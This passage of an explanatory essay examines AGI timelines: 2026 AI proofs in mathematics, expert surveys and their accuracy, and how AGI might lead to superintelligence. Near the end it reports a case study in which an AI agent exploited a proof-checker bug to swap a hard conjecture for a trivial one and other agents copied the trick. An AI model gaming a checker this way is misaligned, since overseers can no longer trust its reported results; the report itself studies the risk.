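The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would give the right answer for both examples. Training would find them if it kept including the old example along with the new one. That is easy with two examples, but it takes a lot of computation when the old material is trillions of tokens.

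Companies also have commercial reasons not to let a model keep learning after release. A company can serve millions of customers cheaply from one set of weights, but it must not let one customer's confidential accounts influence the answers another customer gets. A separate set for each customer would avoid this but costs more. Developers also test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and they would have to repeat those tests daily if the model changed every day.

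The most visible attempts at a solution in 2026 did not change the model's weights. OpenAI's memory features for Astra, for example, keep what it has learned in storage outside the model. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, wants to connect a language model to a graph of concepts that can change after training. He belongs to a small group working on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

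Notes work better for facts, such as where a company files its invoices, than for skills that are hard to put into words. The rule-based medical programs of the 1970s had the same weakness. An accountant who senses that a set of books is wrong may not be able to write down why. Nobody knows how much paid work depends on that kind of knowledge, so a forecaster can reasonably regard the lack of continual learning as either a serious barrier or a minor problem.

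### Can a model have a new idea?

Cao also thinks that language models can't invent anything truly new. He described them to Transformer as "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the mesh finer, but small holes will always remain, and a truly new idea would fall through one. A model can recombine what it has stored, but its concepts were fixed in training.

This claim is hard to test because most human discoveries also combine older ideas. It helps if somebody says beforehand what would count as new, as the mathematician Terence Tao did in March 2026. He told Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are "pretty sure" that a proof would take a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

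The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number $n$, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than $\sqrt{n}$. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, well under the square root of a trillion, which is a million. Before 2026, nobody could prove that the error stays within this limit for every $n$.

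On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers a generalization of the hypothesis to a whole family of related functions. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, they are

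$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc.$$

They look almost the same, but as grids get larger the determinant stays fairly easy to compute and the permanent seems to become hopeless. The conjecture is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of $n$. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least about

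$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c$. Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k \ln n}$, and $(\ln n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \ln n$ whatever $k$ is, so no fixed power is enough.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the method in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Both proofs seem to compress a supposed fast method in a highly nontrivial way, then finish with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique that he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses geometric complexity theory, the research program that human mathematicians had aimed at this question. Cao could call the result a recombination, but specialists had missed it for more than four decades.

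Two other results fit the recombination view less well. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, read the proof on the first evening. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she complained that it was "horribly written", but also said that it introduced a completely new kind of code, unlike either of the well-known ones.

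The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ grids of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps. Researchers had been lowering the exponent since the 1960s, and many were confident that the best possible value was 2. In late November, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A system that could only repeat what experts believed would probably not have arrived at 9/4.

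The search for high-rank elliptic curves went differently. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are fractions, except for at most finitely many. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. People took 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat it within days. The record is now at least 32, after searchers examined roughly $10^{19}$ curves.

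All the new curves come from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta that answering this seems to require "some kind of genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has one. So a huge amount of AI-assisted searching can set records without producing insight. But mathematicians haven't had the idea either, and the article appeared the day before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

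### How much did the mathematicians and the proof checkers contribute?

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he started from an older argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis. He thought of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the right counterpart in the full problem. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". It contributed dozens of steps that amazed him, including the length of a crucial chain of constructions.

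An expert in number theory therefore chose the direction, and most people with access to the same model could not have. Other results needed less guidance. Three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, another question that had been open for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". People still chose the problem, and the three scientists checked and simplified the proof.

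The other contributing factor was Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that lets a computer check every step. The Riemann proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Even if a model had a 99.9999% chance of getting each line right, its chance of producing a flawless proof without checking would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, the model can find each mistake and fix it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one did not hold up.

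Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, documents the checks on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker accepted the proof. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers.

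Lean, a proof checker, can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't make the proof understandable. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Mathematicians may eventually find that the central ideas are simple, or that they are new in a way nobody can yet describe.

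These results are strong evidence for scaling current methods as a whole, including RL and long reasoning, and much weaker evidence for scaling pretraining alone. They show that systems built on language models can make major discoveries. LeCun's remark in Seoul about predictable sequences doesn't explain them well, since mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without being able to predict its steps. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can easily check, with near certainty, whether an answer is right. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding, for which no such checker exists.

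### The companies built on these doubts

Investors have put several billion dollars into alternatives to scaling language models. The table uses Transformer's figures from mid-2026.

| Company | What it is pursuing | Reported funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion | No plans for revenue; V-JEPA 2 came from Meta |
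| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | RL without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models that generate interactive worlds | $1 billion this year, at a valuation of about $5 billion | Real-Time Frame Model, an interactive video generator |
| Odyssey (Cameron) | General-purpose world models | $310 million, at a valuation of $1.45 billion | At a "GPT-2" stage, by Cameron's comparison |
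| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | A design for a strong, light, flexible sheet |

The results don't yet favor any of these approaches over language models. World Labs admits that generated worlds, including its own, can look flawless from above and "fall apart" when someone tries to drive through them. Unreasonable Labs reports that its system suggested giving the sheet a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

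The lack of results so far is weak evidence against the ideas, since most of these companies are young and have little computing power. The money AMI Labs has reportedly raised equals about 2% of the projected cost of the Colossus 2 data center. The large AI companies also study world models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text description into a realistic environment that an agent can explore for a few minutes, and Microsoft is building models that generate video games in real time. If world models are the missing piece, the companies that now scale language models could probably adopt them quickly.

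### Hassabis's middle position

Demis Hassabis accepts part of these objections but still expects AGI soon. He puts the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at about 50%. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he told Bloomberg that calling transformers a dead end, as LeCun does, is "clearly wrong". He answered Sutskever that "we never left the age of research". He told the newsletter Big Technology that known techniques could still improve pretraining, later training and reasoning by plenty. But when the interviewer pointed out that a model can search the web but won't remember what it learns, he agreed that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs.

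Hassabis has also said that, as evidence of creativity, he would want a system to invent its own scientific conjectures and not only prove existing ones. In the same interview, quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said it should be able to invent a game as good as Go, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he now calls his proposal the Einstein Test.

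AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't pass this test, because people had posed all of the famous problems it solved. The result on multiplying grids comes closest. The question was old, but the answer of 9/4 contradicted what many experts believed, so the AI had to find the right statement as well as prove it. Choosing questions worth asking is a further step, and training AI to do it is hard because it may take years to find out whether a question was good.

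Hassabis has nevertheless shortened his forecasts over the year, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. By June he expected it in three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. He uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

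Even odds of a missing idea are compatible with a forecast of two to three years if he expects researchers to find the idea quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing big is missing and, if something is, a 60% chance that someone finds it within three years. The probability that no missing idea stands in the way by then is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8.$$

The 60% is invented, and a skeptic would put it much lower. LeCun has worked for decades toward machines that learn like animals, but neither he nor anyone else has built one that rivals a language model at office work. If the chance of finding the idea in three years is 10%, the total falls to 55%.

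## How divided are AI practitioners, and how good are their forecasts?

LeCun and Hassabis hold opposite views, and surveys give some indication of how many of their colleagues agree with each. In the survey that skeptics cite most often, three-quarters of researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI. In another, most experts expected AGI this century. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AGI to come from methods that don't exist yet.

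### What were the 76% rejecting?

The three-quarters figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the society's report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed the wider research community. When the panel asked how likely scaling current AI approaches was to achieve AGI, 76% of 475 respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

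The survey question covered all current AI approaches, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a judgment on large language models. "Dead end" also overstates the respondents' view, because a method that is insufficient by itself can still be part of whatever works.

"Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, pretraining with RL and tools, or all of these plus additions such as continual learning. Many respondents seem to have thought such additions would not be enough. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% thought a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. It's unclear how they would classify the systems of late 2026. Astra writes small programs while it plays a game, and Claude worked with a proof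 checker on the Riemann hypothesis, so both already combine a neural network with explicit rules.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize the report, told Live Science that all current approaches train large feedforward circuits, which pass information from input to output in a fixed number of steps. He said such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table". His description fits a language model producing a single token better than one reasoning at length, because a model that reasons at length reads its own earlier output and can take as many steps as it needs.

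The methods were also changing while the panel worked. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and RL caught up with pretraining only after the report came out. Progress on the shortcomings the panel listed, which The Decoder summarizes, has been uneven. Models now plan and carry out much longer tasks than they could then, but their weights still don't change with experience.

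Vincent Conitzer, who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety with Russell, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) that AI designing better AI was an abstract, futuristic idea "until recently". He thinks frontier systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it plausible. That isn't a prediction that scaling leads to AGI, but it contrasts sharply with early 2025, when Live Science reported that new models appeared to stagnate.

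Like the AAAI result, Genewein and colleagues see a "relatively broad consensus" among researchers that current methods alone won't reach human-level AGI. But the Genewein group's own expectations are quite different from Russell's. They think AGI may come within a decade, and they consider it equally possible that progress will continue without major obstacles until at least 2030 or that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then. The 76% figure doesn't show how far away researchers think AGI is, because a researcher who expects it in 2032 after two modest inventions and one who expects it in 2090 after a revolution could both have answered "unlikely".

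### One survey, dates from 2040 to 2116

Grace and colleagues did ask for dates. Their 2,778 respondents had all recently published in one of six leading AI venues, and answered in October 2023. The researchers gave each person only some of the questions, so 1,714 answers contributed to the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat workers at every task) and 774 people answered about full automation of labor (the same for every occupation). The dates depended heavily on how they put the question:

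| What respondents estimated | Year |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, naming a year for each of three probabilities | 2040 |
| High-level machine intelligence, naming a probability for each of three years | 2057 |
| High-level machine intelligence, both versions combined | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, both versions combined | 2116 |
| Progress so far toward human level in their own field, which the researchers then extrapolated | 2042 |

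The first four rows give the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The difference between the first two comes from wording alone, since the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions. In one version, respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. In the other, they gave a probability for each of several periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People may have taken the 50-year option as a hint that such a long wait was normal, but there is no way to confirm that from the survey.

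The gap between the task and occupation forecasts has exceeded 60 years in every version of the survey since 2016, so it doesn't depend on one group of respondents. One likely cause is that the occupation group first had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which probably led them to give later dates for all jobs. Only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of seven decades.

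Grace and colleagues got the combined date of 2047 by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaging the curves. This date isn't the typical researcher's answer. Suppose five researchers give chances of 95%, 90%, 40%, 20% and 5% that machines will beat people at every task by 2047. The average is 50%, but the middle answer is 40%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgment calls.

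AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions from earlier surveys, so changes over time are easier to interpret. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. But experts in a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013 had already given a 50% chance of reaching a somewhat less demanding target by 2040 to 2050. Expert forecasts have thus stayed near the middle of the century for more than a decade, despite enormous changes in AI.

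### A panel that predicts its own votes

The Forecasting Research Institute has a more recent estimate from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did.

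The median expert gave an 80% probability and, if AGI comes, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. It would be easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Their conditional forecast puts 25% of the probability before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives rough overall chances of

$$0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\% \text{ by } 2039, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\% \text{ by } 2050, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\% \text{ by } 2065.$$

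The chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the same result as multiplying each panelist's two estimates and then taking the median.

That is ten years later than the 2023 date for a much harder target. A machine that beats workers at every task, including surgery, can also do the office work that the institute's definition of AGI requires, so a single group of people with consistent views would expect the office version first. Some of the difference may arise because the institute also requires the system to be on sale and to convince a majority of the panel. The rest presumably comes from asking different people in a different way, which is a reason not to trust either date to within a decade.

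Critics have objected more generally to having panelists predict what other panelists will think. In the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance. But a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 60% chance of progress so rapid that 95% of the panel will recognize it, and a 40% chance of progress so slow that only 5% will call it rapid. The expected share of votes is

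$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 59\%,$$

but the most likely share is 95%. The panelist could reasonably give either number. After the criticism, the institute reworded its report to describe predicted votes.

The critics also thought that the slow scenario was too fast. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and panelists who doubted that had no slower option. One of the report's authors, not speaking for the institute, replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match.

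The 2026 question about AGI avoids the first problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of the vote. They still had to predict both when a qualifying system would be built and how long people would dispute whether it qualified. A panelist who expected such a system in 2035, followed by five years of dispute, should have answered 2040. However, a vote gives the institute a definite result it can use to reward accurate forecasters.

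### How have the forecasters done so far?

None of these dates for AGI has passed. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 50% likely happen half the time. People can, however, check how the same kinds of forecasters did on questions with nearer dates.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd also included his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of the institute's panel.

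| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
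| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most: no | No |

The mathematics forecast was the worst of these. The median answer from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences was that AI would take about 30 years to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, but it took less than two. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

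On METR's time horizon, AI nearly reached the year-end forecast of the institute's experts within weeks. In the survey that began on April 20, experts expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (The 70 minutes that Huxiu gave for Astra in September was therefore probably an older model's figure.)

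The experts' forecast implies

$$\log_2\left(\frac{3.4}{1.5}\right) \approx 1.2$$

doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That is close to the long-run trend since 2019. Recent models had been improving faster, and a doubling every four months would have led to a forecast of about 6.4 hours. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024.

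Forecasters have done better in other checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The participants had probably followed AI more closely than a typical superforecaster, which may explain why they did better.

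The older record is mixed too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged researchers' overall forecast for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey "just right", although laundry folding remained unsolved. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress, found that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. These findings are compatible because the milestones ranged from essays to robots. Grace and colleagues asked about 18 of the 2016 tasks again in later surveys, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them and earlier dates for three.

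Forecasters on both sides are also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. Anyone unsure how AI would do against human programmers in a contest could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Instead, people gave such narrow and conflicting ranges that at most half could be right, whatever the result.

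Even forecasters who expected very fast progress have revised their dates. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to research had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive projection had put the chance of this below 4%. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, whereas the institute's experts had given AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's figure, though, and METR said that a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it.

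### Who answers, and what do they stand to gain?

About 67% of the AAAI respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. That 19% is roughly 90 people, and all of them could have been among the 114 of 475 respondents who did not call success unlikely. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the published total about what people in industry thought, let alone the small number who train the largest models.

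Academics' views still matter, since they know the methods and most don't own shares in an AI company. But few of them can run experiments at the scale in dispute or try unreleased systems. They may also have interests of their own. A researcher who has spent twenty years on symbolic reasoning would find it easier to win grants if language models turned out to need it. Founders of companies pursuing alternatives to language models have raised billions of dollars on the premise that those models lack something.

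On the other side, AI companies need investors to believe that more computing power will pay off. Russell told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down". This could explain why executives would sound confident even if they were wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Todd found that executives' recent forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had no comparable financial interest. Seeing models before anyone else probably helped the executives.

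In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing such work. The signatories include Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees who cared only about their shares would have little reason to ask for a way to slow their employers down. But only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues share their view.

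Outside the companies, opinion on the pace of development may be shifting too. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and respondents differ, so the two results aren't direct evidence that opinion has changed.

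Jobs and money can't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Where researchers studied also matters. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

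### Are the dates for AGI too late?

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, the simplest correction is to make their dates for AGI earlier. Todd had expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and models reached 94% in about a quarter of the expected time. Dividing the 31 years until 2057 by four would move the date for even odds of AGI to around 2034.

But there is no good reason to think the same ratio applies. RL works best in mathematics and programming, so fast progress there is weak evidence about how AI will handle a nurse manager's job or a long negotiation. Revenue is an even less direct guide, because a company can earn a lot from software that helps employees without replacing them. A combined $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world's output.

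The misses in Todd's table are also less independent than they look, because scores on two difficult tests and the length of software tasks all depend on how fast models improve. One wrong assumption about that trend could have made every forecast wrong. Todd chose the forecasts himself, after arguing in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He was open about his own errors, but a different selection might have produced a less one-sided result, as Epoch AI's did.

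That most forecasters were right about GDP and employment doesn't rescue the late dates either, since economic effects can lag years behind an ability.

The failed mathematics forecast is more relevant than any benchmark score because, like forecasts of AGI, it covered decades. It shows that researchers' 30-year forecasts can be wrong by almost 30 years. Mathematical work is unusually easy to check, so the error may be smaller for other office work and smaller still for physical jobs, where researchers' earlier forecasts were sometimes too optimistic. Still, the panel's estimate of a 20% chance by 2039 of AI that can do nearly all office work looks too low. The panel gave it before Astra and before the mathematical results of the fall, and had just assumed that time horizons would return to their slower trend.

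## Would AGI lead to superintelligence?

A correct date for AGI would not settle whether or how soon superintelligence would follow. The answer depends partly on how AGI and superintelligence are defined. Much of the rest depends on whether software that does AI research would speed up the field faster than the field's problems get harder.

### How high is the bar?

Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with an institution rather than a person. They define it as a system that can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must finish within a year and be able to do this in virtually every area of human activity. That many experts would be comparable to a large corporation or a whole specialized research field. The definition limits them to 2010 technology because they could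 otherwise build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

Other definitions require much less. Bostrom's refers to human performance without mentioning organizations, and the top level in the framework from Morris and colleagues only requires a system to outperform every individual. A system slightly better than the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law would qualify, though a drug company's research department might still outperform it. The US government's new usage covers all AI, so it requires no particular level of performance.

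The time between AGI and superintelligence also depends on how AGI is defined. The DeepMind report defines AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and a system that equaled experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat strong professionals in every office occupation, which is closer to superintelligence. People who use the institute's definition should therefore expect a shorter wait, even if they agree with the DeepMind researchers about what companies will build.

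### Four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once:

1. **More scale.** Developers keep increasing compute, data and model size. Only this route has a long record that forecasters can extrapolate. Longer reasoning alone would probably not be enough, because its benefits currently level off fairly quickly.
2. **Paradigm shifts.** A new architecture or way of learning might need far less data or energy, but developers might recognize its value only after paying to test it at a large scale.
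3. **Groups of agents.** Many AGIs could divide up work in automated companies or trade with each other in markets. The group could then be superintelligent even if none of its members was.
4. **Recursive self-improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. It can do this by writing better code and designing better chips, by producing data that trains the next model, or by specializing, so that a group of agents saves resources and can spend them on growing.

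One possible obstacle, which affects single systems more than groups, is that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form basic new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, suspects this, and Yuan Cao suspects something similar. The report gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but only on what people knew before Newton. Without calculus or a theory of gravity, this model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, new concepts would have to come from interacting with the physical world, and only as fast as physical experiments allow.

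The thought experiment is a harsh test, since no person of that time could have passed it either. The advance took many people more than two centuries.

### Would many copies of an AGI be enough?

A company that has built one AGI can copy its file and run as many copies as its chips allow. Each copy begins with everything the original has learned. Better chips or more efficient software also let every copy think faster. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They think it would be hard to deny that this amounts to superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a person.

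The amount of work in their definition would not be a problem. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of work. If each copy works 20 times as fast as a person, the number of copies needed to do that in one year is

$$\frac{300{,}000}{20} = 15{,}000,$$

provided the work divides perfectly. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company that could run 1,500 copies of its first AGI could run 15,000 a year later at about the same cost.

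But the comparison is with experts, and the DeepMind report's AGI only has to match the median person. Fifteen thousand people of ordinary ability would not replace the world's university physics departments. The first AGI will probably be far better than the median person at many subjects, as current models are, which strengthens the copying argument. The argument is still much more convincing for an AGI that matches experts than for one that barely meets the report's definition.

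Some work also can't go faster. If a fraction $f$ of a project takes a fixed time and the rest goes $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Suppose a ten-year drug project includes three years of waiting to see how patients respond. Even if the copies do everything else a thousand times as fast, the project still takes about three years, a speedup of 3.3. The DeepMind definition requires finishing in a tenth of the time, so such waiting can make up at most 10% of a project's original length. Most of mathematics and much of programming would meet that limit, but medicine and farming often wouldn't, unless the AI found a way to learn the same thing from shorter experiments.

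Thinking can be sequential too. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand copies of an AGI may take as long to finish it as one copy, though a faster copy would take less time.

Large groups also spend a lot of effort on coordination. Among 30,000 people there are about 450 million pairs who might need to talk, so companies rely on layers of managers, and each layer passes on only a little of what it knows. AGIs could share far more, and far faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers. They say it is an open question how efficient such groups would be, and want researchers to measure how a group's ability grows with its size.

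Another weakness of identical copies is that they can all make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will almost certainly be right. If 1,001 copies with the same 60% accuracy all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Different instructions and experiences would make the copies less alike, but nobody knows how much of the benefit of human diversity this would provide.

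Copies can spread bad ideas as quickly as good ones. In a 2026 case study that the DeepMind report describes, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A group of AGIs could waste a lot of work if nobody could check its results reliably.

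### A model of the self-improvement loop

Copying AI researchers gives a company more of them. Recursive self-improvement would also make them more capable, and they would then use that ability to make further improvements. Whether this process speeds up or slows to a stop depends on two numbers.

Let $S$ be the capability of AI software, on a scale where doubling $S$ lets the same chips do twice as much research. A simple model of its growth rate is

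$$g = c \times \frac{R^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

- $g$ is the growth rate of $S$, and $c$ is a constant.
- $R$ is the research effort.
- $\lambda$ is the return to effort. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of $S$ means that the same effort produces about 29% less growth.

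Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $R$ grows in proportion to $S$, and the formula becomes

$$g = c \times S^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

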